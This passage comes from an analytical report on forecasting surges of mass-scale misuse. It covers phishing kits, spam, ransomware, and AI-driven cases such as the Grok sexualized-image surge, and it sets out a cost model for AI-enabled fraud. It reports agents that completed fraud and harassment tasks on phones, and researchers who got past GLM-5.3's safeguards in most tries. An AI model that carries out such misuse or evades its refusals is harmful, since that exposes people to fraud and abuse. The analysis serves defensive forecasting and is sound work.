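Tycoon 2FA is a better test because it was much larger and two companies tracked it closely. On 4 March 2026, Europol announced the seizure of 330 of its web addresses. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that activity fell to 25% of its earlier level for two days and then returned to normal. Microsoft found a longer effect and described the recovery as partial. Emails linked to Tycoon 2FA fell 15% in March, even though almost a third of the month's emails came in three days near its start.

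CrowdStrike counted incidents among its own customers, including accounts that criminals had broken into, while Microsoft counted emails. Phishers may have sent fewer emails that month and still broken into as many accounts. The drop was also smaller than the one in January, when Tycoon 2FA emails fell 54% before anyone had seized its addresses. Microsoft suggests that two things contributed to the January drop: the end of the holidays and its action against RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon customers used to send emails.

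Other kits grew as Tycoon 2FA shrank. Microsoft tracks phishing that puts a fake "prove you are human" test in front of the login page. Tycoon 2FA hosted more than three quarters of these sites at the end of 2025 but only 41% in March, when emails of this type more than doubled to 11.9 million. If Tycoon 2FA's share of emails matched its share of sites, other kits accounted for about 7 million emails in March, more than all kits combined in February.

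Customers can easily switch suppliers, so a sender who uses several loses little when one closes. On 17 March, someone sent more than 1.5 million emails to 179,000 organisations, apparently with a single sending tool, and the fake pages came from Tycoon 2FA, Kratos and EvilTokens.

The takedown of Tycoon 2FA could not have reduced total phishing much. CrowdStrike puts the kit's output at just over 30 million emails in a single month, which is about 1% of the 2.9 billion phishing emails that Microsoft detected in January 2026. In the same article, CrowdStrike says that Tycoon 2FA accounted for 62% of the phishing Microsoft blocked in mid-2025, but that figure must refer to a narrower category.

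More takedowns followed that summer. In June, Interpol closed SniperDz and the FBI seized servers and money from Outsider, which had used over a million phishing addresses, according to *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Outsider had produced 700 new pages by September. In July, German and American authorities took down Kratos and more than 200 servers. *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* (Claessens, 2026) reports that over 1,800 criminals had rented it for 15,000 campaigns a month and police arrested its administrator. In September, Microsoft took EvilTokens offline and worked with British police, who arrested two men.

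The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* counted 2.2 million phishing reports from May to July 2026, 43% more than in the previous three months. It is too early to judge the closures of Kratos and EvilTokens, which may last longer because they involved arrests. CrowdStrike notes that seizing infrastructure has seldom worked for long when police could not also arrest people or seize their assets. Merrill expected the Lighthouse group to disappear for a while and then return, perhaps under another name, because the business was so lucrative.

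### Price, quality or service

Kit price was the worst guide to growth. It had reached zero by 2008, and a forecaster who expected a surge within a year or two would have had no reason to predict that phishing would keep growing long afterward. Many criminals later chose to pay hundreds of dollars a month even though simple kits remained almost free. As with robocalls, the cheap part of the attempt did not limit volume.

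Kit quality helps explain which products succeeded. Tycoon 2FA became one of the largest services within two years because it could break into accounts that simple kits could not. But there were fewer phishing sites in 2024 and 2025 than in the spring of 2023, before Tycoon 2FA existed. Better kits probably kept phishing profitable as defences improved, so a forecaster would see a lack of decline rather than a surge.

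The service around the kit probably did the most to make phishing mass-scale, largely because it widened the choice of targets. All but two of the kits that Cova and colleagues collected imitated just one organisation each, and together the kits covered 49 organisations. In the second quarter of 2026, APWG counted 941 imitated brands, half of them with five attacks or fewer. A criminal is unlikely to build a page from scratch for five attacks, but imitating such a brand makes sense when a subscription includes hundreds of templates or when AI can produce the page.

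The timing supports this only loosely. Rented services may have existed by 2016, and the site count fell after April 2023 while new services were still opening. The number of paying subscribers would be a better predictor than the existence of a service, because it shows how many criminals expect to make money. But the subscriber numbers for LabHost, RaccoonO365 and Kratos became public only when the authorities or Microsoft acted against those services.

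## How well the price threshold predicted past surges

A simple test of the price method is whether the misuse took off within two years of an attempt becoming profitable. A case counts as a hit if it did and a miss if it took off later or never. A case is too vague to score if the records don't show which happened.

| | Email spam | Robocalls | Phishing kits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price crossed break-even | By 1996, for high-margin goods | Unknown, but calls were cheap enough by 2016 | By 2008, when some kits were free |
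| Take-off | Most likely 2002 | Probably 2010–14 | Unknown |
| Lag | At least six years | Unknown | Unknown |
| What else changed | Open proxies, then botnets and affiliate programmes | Internet calling companies, lists of numbers for sale, call centres | Rented services, kits that get past sign-in codes |
| Would a forecast at the time have helped? | No, it would have been about five years early | Yes, as a warning without a date | No, kit prices gave no hint of the later growth |
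| Score | Miss | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |

The method has not clearly predicted any past surge. The 2007–2010 warnings about phone spam come closest, because mass robocalling did follow, and a regulator who believed them could have acted about ten years before the TRACED Act. But the experts said only that it would happen "soon", which is too vague to score.

All three cases were chosen because they surged. They can show how many surges were cheap beforehand, but forecasting requires knowing what share of cheap abuses later surge. If 30 abuses were cheap in 2004 and three of them surged, someone who predicted a surge in every one would have been wrong 90% of the time. Nobody keeps a list of cheap abuses that never surged. The nearest substitute is the set of abuses that experts publicly predicted at the time, but it leaves out the ones nobody thought of.

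### Instant-message spam and phone worms

In April 2004, the research firm Radicati forecast that by 2008 spam would grow from 45% to 74% of email and from 5% to 39% of instant messages (MarkJ, 2004, *E-Mail Deluged By SPAM In 2008*). The email forecast was close but slightly low, as spam reached 81.2% of email in 2008 (figures reported in Schaffhauser, 2009, *Spam and Botnets Litter E-Mail Usage*). The instant-message forecast failed. *Spammers Return to 'Spim' to Lure Victims* (2009) gives no percentage for 2008, but it reports that instant-message spam peaked in 2004 and that spammers then ignored the channel for years before returning in early 2009, which makes a 39% share in 2008 unlikely.

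Instant-message spam grew fast at first. The Vindicator's *An instant hassle* quotes Ferris Research's counts of 125 million messages in 2002 and 500 million in 2003, and its forecast of 2 billion for 2004. Radicati expected only 1.2 billion that year, as The Register reported. *The advent of spim* (Rainie, 2005) reported that nearly 17 million American adults had received some by early 2005. By Ferris's counts, the spam more than met the doubling part of the take-off rule in 2003, but it later faded.

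Sending an instant message, like sending an email, cost almost nothing, but the sender also needed an account, which the platform's owner could close. For *Analyzing Network and Content Characteristics of Spim using Honeypots*, Trivedi, Judge and Krasser set up a decoy machine that looked like an open proxy and recorded what spammers sent through it for two weeks. It logged 20,256 spam messages from 6,952 accounts, or about three per account. The researchers thought spammers kept the number per account low to avoid detection. At that rate, a million messages would need about 343,000 accounts. Even at a tenth of a cent each, the accounts alone would cost $343 per million messages, more than the highest price Goodman and Rounthwaite found for email spam in 2004. This estimate is probably too high, since the same accounts may have sent other messages that the decoy didn't record.

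At least 29% of the internet addresses sending this spam had already behaved like email spammers. The people controlling those machines could therefore choose between instant messaging and email, and email let them run their own servers. Cooney (2004), in *Spim city*, noted at the time that closed networks made instant-message spammers easier to catch, but also reported experts' predictions of havoc. Techdirt's *Deflating The Spim Hype* argued that the problem would probably stay small.

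Phone worms drew even stronger warnings. After researchers reported the first one, Cabir, in June 2004, analysts immediately predicted a wave of malicious phone software (Naraine, *Cell Phone Viruses*, 2005). A Symantec director said serious trouble was two to five years away (Route Fifty, *The clock is ticking on cellular vulnerability*, 2004). By November 2006, there were more than 300 kinds of malicious phone software, according to Scientific American's *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006).

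A worm copies itself, so each further attempt costs its author nothing. *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (2009) used a phone company's billing records to simulate how a phone worm might spread. A worm that sent itself by picture message to everyone in the phone's address book could infect all vulnerable phones within hours, but only if their operating system had a large enough market share. Otherwise most of an infected phone's contacts would be immune and the outbreak would stay small. The study predicted a serious threat once one system's market share passed that threshold. Android had most of the smartphone market by 2015, yet *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) found that no real outbreak had occurred.

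A better reason for doubt, already mentioned in the Route Fifty article, was that criminals had little to gain from infecting a phone. Even a free attempt is barely worth the trouble when the expected income is near zero. According to a ten-year retrospective by OpenText Cybersecurity, criminals went after apps and mobile payments once phones became worth attacking, and the worms that experts had feared never appeared.

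A forecaster who looked only at the cost of sending would have been wrong in both cases. Someone who compared the full price with the income could have predicted phone worms correctly in 2004. Instant-message spam would have been harder to predict, because the answer depended on the price of accounts and how long they lasted.

### Ransomware and the problem of getting paid

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. CryptoLocker, the program that made it notorious in 2013, spread mainly by email, which had been cheap to send for more than a decade. The bigger change was in how criminals collected the money. According to *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023), CryptoLocker at first accepted Bitcoin and three prepaid payment services, then only Bitcoin. Paying through one of those services, MoneyPak, cost American victims more than paying in Bitcoin, perhaps because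 the criminals lost part of each MoneyPak payment to middlemen.

Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so the problem that made password thieves depend on money mules largely disappears. Suppose a gang demands $300 and keeps half when victims pay by voucher, but nearly all when they pay in Bitcoin. Switching to Bitcoin almost doubles its break-even price but leaves the price of an attempt the same, so a forecaster who tracked only the price of an attempt would see no change.

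*Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) attributes the criminals' "high level of impunity" to a combination of cryptocurrency, strong encryption and Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Bitcoin had existed since 2009, four years before CryptoLocker, so anyone who predicted a surge from this new way to collect money would also have had to guess the delay.

The amounts paid are uncertain. *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns* (2018) traced payments to twenty ransomware families and found 51,766 payments to CryptoLocker's addresses, worth about $42.3 million. That averages $817, nearly three times the usual $300 ransom, so many of those transfers may not have been ransoms. For CryptoWall, a later family, the study used a stricter filter and counted 3,730 ransoms averaging $595, which fits a demand that started at $500 and rose to $1,000 for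 late payers. Because the study covers only Bitcoin, it can't show how much victims had previously paid by voucher, or how sharply the total rose. The evidence that cash-out was the trigger is therefore mostly the order of events and the choice of Bitcoin by CryptoLocker's operators.

### Four recent surges with AI

Anyone can submit a story to the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* for free. The magazine pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $120 to $2,640 each (Willison, 2023). Its editor, Neil Clarke, wrote in *A Concerning Trend* (2023) that spammy submissions had been increasing since early in the pandemic. Before October 2022 the magazine banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or machine-written stories. It banned 50 in December, just after ChatGPT came out, and nearly 120 in January, according to Fast Company Middle East. By noon on 20 February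 it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, and Clarke stopped taking submissions (NPR Illinois, *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*, 2023).

This is the clearest evidence for the price argument. The cost of producing a story collapsed, nothing else about the magazine is known to have changed, and submissions surged in under three months. The people sending the stories were getting banned rather than paid, but the cost had fallen below what they hoped to earn. When an attempt costs almost nothing, even a mistaken hope of payment is enough to motivate it. Clarke blamed websites that promote writing as easy money, and said that magazines with higher pay and no closing dates were hit hardest. Strange Horizons, which was open to submissions only for a limited time for a special issue, reported no big spike.

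*Clarkesworld* later reopened and received 14,805 submissions in 2025, excluding those that led to bans (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). That was about 130 more a month than in 2024. The editors also received about 130 more stories a month that they suspected, but could not be sure, were written with AI assistance, enough to account for the whole increase.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program used by a vast range of devices, received two successive surges of security reports. In 2025, people hoping for cash rewards used AI to write a growing number of false reports. The project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the false reports then stopped being a problem, but reports overall arrived at roughly double the 2025 rate. About 15–16% of these reports described real vulnerabilities, at least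 as high a share as before AI. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the project received more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in a later post that by the autumn every report involved AI to some extent.

Taking away the money should have reduced the number of attempts. It may have deterred the people sending junk, but better AI arrived at about the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. The people who kept sending reports probably wanted credit for their finds or wanted to help. The second surge is hardly misuse, even though it has exhausted the maintainers, and a forecaster who counted only reports would have mistaken it for a worse version of the first.

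The music streaming service Deezer has the best series of counts:

| Date | AI-generated tracks uploaded per day |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 |

The first figure comes from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the next four from TechCentral.ie (2026), and the last from Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Uploads nearly quadrupled in the year to April 2026. On peak days AI tracks make up more than half of all uploads, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had faked them to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer keeps AI tracks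 out of its recommendations and pays nothing for streams it identifies as fake. All these figures depend on Deezer's own detection software, which it also sells.

The surge on the social network X was much faster. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edited people's photos on request and posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot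 generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026).

A fall in price did not set off the Grok surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a news report from May 2025 that people were already using Grok to undress women in public on X. The surge began seven months later, on the day Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. A rise in price seems to have helped end it. On 8 January X limited image-making to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. But other factors may also have contributed to the drop, since payment makes users easier to identify and several governments were already investigating.

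| Case | Cheap tool available | Surge | Lag | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarkesworld* | November 2022 | February 2023 | Under three months | Payment per word |
| curl, false reports | November 2022 | 2025 | About two years or more | Cash reward |
| curl, accurate reports | Unknown | March 2026 | Unknown | Credit, or a wish to help |
| Deezer | Unknown | By April 2026 | Unknown | Royalties |
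| Grok | By May 2025 | 31 December 2025 | At least seven months | Attention, harassment |

Only *Clarkesworld* had a clearly short lag. Grok's lag looks short if measured from Musk's post, but a forecaster would have had to predict the post.

In all four cases the last step was easy and either free or cheap. Anyone could send a story or a bug report or type a request to Grok, and music distributors charge little for each track. *Clarkesworld*, curl and Deezer already paid strangers for stories, bug reports or music, so abusers could collect money without a money mule. X offered an audience instead, because Grok was built into the platform where people would see the images. Earlier tools for making such images "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform", Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told Conger and colleagues.

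In both cases, one organisation controlled access and could change the rules overnight. *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions, and X began charging. Neither surge could therefore meet a take-off rule that requires a doubled level to last a year. For abuses that pass through a single platform, a forecaster needs weekly counts and a threshold for total harm. Otherwise, millions of images can appear without counting as a take-off.

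### Price against its rivals

Four other things might predict a surge better than the cost of sending: a packaged service that beginners can rent, a working cash-out route, a large reachable population, and slow defences. The table gives a rough judgment of whether each was in place when the abuse surged or, in the last two rows, when experts expected a surge.

| Case | Cheap to send | Packaged service | Cash-out | Large population | Slow defences |
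|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robocalls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing kits | Yes | Yes | Difficult | Yes | Partly |
| Ransomware | Yes | Mostly later | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Instant-message spam | Yes, except for accounts | No sign of one | Yes | Partly | No |
| Phone worms | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |

Sending was cheap in every case, so low sending costs don't distinguish the surges from the failures. Cash-out explains why phone worms failed but not why instant-message spam did, since instant-message spam could send people to the same kind of website as email spam. A large population distinguishes surges from failures best, but *Clarkesworld* is one magazine, and 500 stories were enough to make it close submissions. Slow defences predict surges fairly well, including Grok's. A week after X's first restrictions, 29% of the sexualised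 images of children in the campaign group's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. But people usually find out how slow a defence is only during the surge. One earlier sign is whether a single company can close the abuser's account. That was true of instant messaging but much less so of email or phone calls.

Someone who believes that price is the main driver can answer that these rival factors all affect the same profit calculation. A packaged service lowers fixed costs, and a cash-out route raises the share of income kept. A large population spreads fixed costs over more attempts, and slow defences raise the conversion rate. By this calculation, phone worms never became profitable and instant-message spam may have stopped being profitable, as the threshold would predict. The *Clarkesworld* case shows how quickly people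 respond to a lower price when price was the obstacle.

This defence makes the method very hard to refute. If the price and the income include everything that matters, a forecaster can explain any surge, or the lack of one, by whether attempts had become profitable. This broad version is probably close to the truth for crimes committed for money, but a forecaster can rarely measure all its inputs in advance. The narrow version, which tracks the cost of sending, is easy to measure but predicted poorly for both email spam and Grok.

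Price therefore looks more like a necessary condition than a main driver. It is most useful for predicting which misuses will not surge yet. A scam that needs an hour of paid labour per target and earns ten cents is unlikely to become mass-scale, whatever the other conditions. There are exceptions, because some people wrongly believe a scheme will pay, and some abusers don't want money. Once an attempt is clearly cheap enough, further price drops are little help in predicting when a surge will come, and the forecaster should watch whichever condition is still missing.

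### How little a few cases can prove

Three correct predictions out of three would not have proved much either, because a method that is right only 37% of the time gets three in a row about once in twenty tries. Patterns are also easy to find in the table above, which has six rows and five predictors, especially when the person filling in "partly" already knows which abuses surged. The cases aren't independent, since robocalls and phishing are often two routes to the same fraud, and instant-message spammers often used the same machines as email spammers.

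The greater danger is choosing the threshold after the outcome is known. The two-year window at the start of this section has that flaw, because it was chosen with spam's long lag in view. The break-even price leaves even more room for choice, because it depends on which income from spam is used, and nobody had specified that in 1996. If we use the income from mortgage spam, the price crossed the threshold by 1996 and the forecast was wrong. Howard Carmack's much lower income could put the crossing as late as 2001, if open proxies only then made sending cheap enough, and the forecast would be correct.

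## Projecting the cost of an AI capability

Price is most useful for ruling out a surge, so a forecaster needs to know how long it will continue to rule one out. For an attempt made with AI, this means working out today's price, estimating how fast it is falling, and extending the curve until it reaches the break-even price or flattens out above it.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. The price per attempt is:

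(tokens per try × price per token ÷ share of tries finished) + human time + delivery + accounts + cash-out

A try counts as finished once the AI completes its task, even if the attempt then earns nothing, so the share of tries that finish differs from the conversion rate.

Suppose a gang uses an AI agent (a model that operates software by itself) to file false claims for lost parcels with online shops. Each try uses 300,000 tokens at $2 per million, or 60 cents, and the agent finishes two tries in three, so a finished claim costs 90 cents in tokens. A worker paid $3 an hour spends 36 seconds on each finished claim, which adds 3 cents. Delivery is free because the shops take claims online. A $5 shopping account lasts for 100 claims, which adds 5 cents, and the accounts that receive the refunds add another 2 cents. Each finished claim therefore costs $1.00. If one claim in 200 brings in $10,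 the break-even price is 5 cents per claim, and the gang loses an average of 95 cents on each one.

If the people who handle the refunds take a percentage, the forecaster should subtract it from income, as with money mules, and not count it again as a cost. The sum is also correct only if a failed try wastes nothing but tokens. If half-finished claims got accounts closed, the account cost would rise.

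To draw the cost curve, the forecaster repeats this calculation every few months with the cheapest model that still does the task equally well. Token prices alone would give a different answer, because models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter article by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an example. To solve about 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and its GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Token use fell about ninefold, but GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold.

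### A measured case: agents that use phones

In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured most of the inputs to the first part of this formula. They studied agents that operate a phone by reading and tapping its screen, and gave them misuse tasks based on real cases, including fraud, harassment and fake reviews. Five models tried 50 of the tasks on a real phone. A person approved every action and blocked the final harmful one, such as sending a message.

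| Model | Finished | Refused | Time per task | Token cost per task | Token cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86% | 14% | 320 seconds | 21.5 cents | 25 cents |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 272 seconds | 3.75 cents | 4.8 cents |
| GPT-5.4-medium | 6% | 76% | 204 seconds | 12.1 cents | $2.02 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 96% | 0% | 89 seconds | Near zero | Near zero |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 78% | 0% | 58 seconds | Near zero | Near zero |

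The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks finished. The hosted models' costs are probably too high, because each is exactly 30 times the study's cost per step, and 30 steps was the most an agent could take.

AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl are small open-weight models that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Running GUI-Owl for 58 seconds on a graphics card that draws 450 watts uses about a tenth of a cent of electricity. If the card costs $2,000 and is in constant use for three years, its purchase price adds about the same amount.

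A person needed 78 seconds per task, which would cost 6.5 cents at $3 an hour. At that wage, Gemini costs nearly four times as much as the person, Seed slightly less, and GUI-Owl about a thirtieth as much.

Sun and colleagues set separate pass marks for capability, speed and cost, since an agent that passes one test can fail another. They tested capability on a larger set of 144 tasks, in which the agent had to match a recorded route step by step. The pass mark was 27%. Seed scored roughly that, although it finished 78% of the tasks on the phone. The time limit was 312 seconds, four times the human time, and Gemini exceeded it by less than eight seconds. Three small open-weight models passed all three tests, but one never ran on the real phone.

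The pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, but a forecaster can use the measurements without them. Speed matters if phones or accounts are scarce. At 58 seconds per task, one phone could make nearly 1,500 attempts a day, compared with 270 at Gemini's speed.

The study left out the cost of phones and app accounts. It also didn't test how the apps would respond to large numbers of messages, because a person blocked the last step. Its finding that small agents may be ready for automated misuse at scale therefore holds for the AI's part of the work, but the cost of keeping accounts open is still unknown.

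### How fast the price of a fixed task falls

Epoch AI measured how fast the token price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI has since called this study less than ideal evidence, partly because it leaves out the extra tokens that newer reasoning models use to work through a problem before answering.

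*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and keeps only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among these models, and almost half as fast when all models were included. Epoch AI's newsletter article also gives 5-fold to 10-fold, "very roughly", which is the best current estimate for a task near the limit of what AI can do.

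Token prices within one class of model fall much more slowly than the cost of a fixed task. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, so neither halves within a year. The rates probably differ because this year's economy model can do tasks that previously required an expensive one. A forecaster who used Du's economy rate would predict that a 20-fold fall takes almost five years, but at fivefold a year it takes less than two.

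How long prices can keep falling depends on why they are falling. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Competition can't lower prices forever, because profit margins can only shrink to zero. A threefold fall per year is therefore a sensible slow case for a projection.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year as algorithms improve. The price of using a model may fall at a different rate, although models that need less training are often smaller and cheaper to run. If algorithms keep improving, the price of a fixed task could keep falling even if chips stopped getting cheaper.

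### Why the rate depends on the task

The average combines very different rates for easy and hard tasks. On the PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. A 20-fold fall would take ten months at the first rate and more than five and a half years at the second. The researchers suggest that makers of strong models have more ways to cut costs, such as training a small model on a large one's answers.

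Many abuses need only modest AI capability, so the slow rate may suit them better. But the AI part of such an attempt often costs very little already. In those cases the rate hardly matters, because accounts, labour and cash-out make up most of the cost.

Benchmarks may also make the fall in price look faster than it is for real work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on a larger model's output do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents, however good their training. There is less evidence on practical tasks. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price points for software engineering, compared with 138 for the science questions.

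Some abuses need a better model every year because their targets improve their defences. If shops learn to spot last year's false claims, a gang has to pay for a more capable model to keep its conversion rate. Its costs then depend less on the falling price of a fixed benchmark score and more on the price of the best models, which rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year on the same benchmarks. Phishers similarly moved to more expensive kits because of sign-in codes.

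### Waiting for an open-weight model

A closed model's listed price matters little to an abuser who can't buy access. Closed models run only on servers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can refuse requests and block customers. An abuser who can't get past these controls has to wait for an open-weight model that does the task equally well.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other leading open-weight models were between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

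Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI has put the average delay at three months, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, found a delay of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the delay for a new kind of abuse.

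*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found a delay on cyber tasks about twice Raschka's general figure. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, compared an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with closed models and found a delay of four months on narrow cyber tasks and seven months on longer ones. Its earlier tests had found a delay of 6–10 months.

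The cyber delay may not be longer than the general one. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, matched GLM-5.2, which dates from June 2026, to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. By that comparison, it was six months behind in general ability and four in cyber. Until the measures give consistent results, a forecaster could assume a delay of three to seven months for either kind of task, and up to ten for an unusual one.

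Forecasters should add this delay only for abuses that need nearly the best model available. For easier tasks, it has already passed. Gundlach and colleagues found that by November 2025, most of the low- and medium-priced models with the best performance for their price were open-weight, while closed models had the highest scores.

### What safeguards add to the price

Refusals, account bans and monitoring each raise a different part of the cost of misuse. Refusals reduce the share of attempts that finish the task. In the phone study, GPT-5.4-medium cost at most 12 cents per attempt, but it refused so often that each finished task cost up to $2.02. The actual cost per finished task is probably lower, because a refusal ends the attempt early.

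Refusal rates also depend on the task and on how researchers measure them. Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment tasks at the first step but only 1.4% of fraud tasks, which look more like ordinary phone use. GPT-5.4-medium refused 38% of tasks at the first step and 76% over full runs on the phone. A forecaster who tested only the first reply would have underestimated how much GPT-5.4-medium's refusals add to the cost of misuse.

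Banning an account raises the abuser's cost per attempt, because the price of the account is spread over fewer attempts. Monitoring gets accounts banned sooner, and the records it leaves make punishment more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an open-weight model on the abuser's own computer has no usage log or provider audit trail, and that the abuser can weaken or remove its refusals with a little extra training.

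Getting a model to refuse more often costs developers money. When Sun and colleagues had Seed check its own output for harm, its refusal rate rose from 8% to 95%, but each task used about 2.7 times as many tokens. Someone misusing an open-weight model would leave out the check.

Safeguards on closed models can raise an abuser's costs only up to the cost of using an open-weight model instead. Suppose an attempt with a closed model costs 10 cents in tokens, refusals double that, and bans add another 20 cents, for a total of 40 cents. If someone then releases an open-weight model that does the same work on rented hardware for 15 cents, the abuser's cost falls by more than half in a day, even though no seller has changed a price.

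Safeguards on an open-weight model may add little to the cost of misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. At that rate, an abuser needs about 1.6 tries on average, which raises the token cost by at most 56%. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer.

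### From $1 to 5 cents

The parcel gang needs its price to fall 20-fold, from $1.00 to 5 cents. That would take about 16 months if the whole price fell tenfold a year, or about 33 months if it fell threefold a year.

But as AI gets cheaper, only the 90 cents for tokens falls. The gang's other 10 cents are its cost floor, so an attempt can never get down to the break-even price of 5 cents. If token prices fall tenfold a year, an attempt will cost 19 cents after one year and about 11 cents after two.

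A cost floor below the threshold also delays the date. In this table, every attempt starts at $1.00, and only the part of the cost above the floor falls.

| Cost floor | Tenfold a year | Fivefold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 22 months | 33 months |
| 3 cents | 20 months | 29 months | 42 months |
| 4 cents | 24 months | 34 months | 50 months |
| 10 cents | Never | Never | Never |

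With a 4-cent floor, the cost of tokens has to fall from 96 cents to 1 cent, which takes about 50% longer than with no floor. When the floor is close to the threshold, a one-cent difference in account costs can change the wait as much as a large difference in how fast AI gets cheaper.

The gang could still break even if its floor fell far enough. If its accounts lasted for 1,000 claims instead of 100, the floor would drop to 5.5 cents. If software also replaced the worker, the floor would be 2.5 cents, and the gang would break even in about 19 months if the AI cost fell tenfold a year. Shops that closed accounts faster would raise the floor again. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate for each part of the floor, and for most abuses nobody publishes those prices regularly.

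### A range instead of a date

A single date hides how irregular price falls are. In their 2016 paper *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, the economists J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and tested this on 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates and comparing the results with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the squared error to expect is:

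(size of yearly shocks)² × (years ahead + years ahead² ÷ years of past data)

The first term in the second bracket covers future shocks. The second term covers the chance that the forecaster has misjudged the trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes and the shorter the record is.

Suppose the token cost of some task fell threefold, fivefold and tenfold in the last three years, and the attempt has no cost floor. At the average rate of about 5.3-fold a year, the price would fall from $1 to 5 cents in 22 months. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with an allowance for estimating the shocks from only three years of data, gives a 10% chance that the price will be below 5 cents after 12 months and a 90% chance after 46 months. The range extends further above 22 months than below it because a slow decline can add years to the wait, while a fast one can shorten it only by months.

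Ten years of data with equally large shocks would narrow the range to 15–33 months, so much of the uncertainty comes from AI's short price history. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, so the real range is probably wider than either of these.

Forecasters need to treat uncertainty about the floor separately, because the floor affects whether the price ever reaches the threshold. A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of a lasting floor above 5 cents can give at most a 60% chance that the price will ever fall to 5 cents, however fast tokens become cheaper.

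### When a smooth curve misleads

Even token prices can fall in jumps. Epoch AI's data include the cheapest models that matched GPT-4's score on the PhD-level science questions:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
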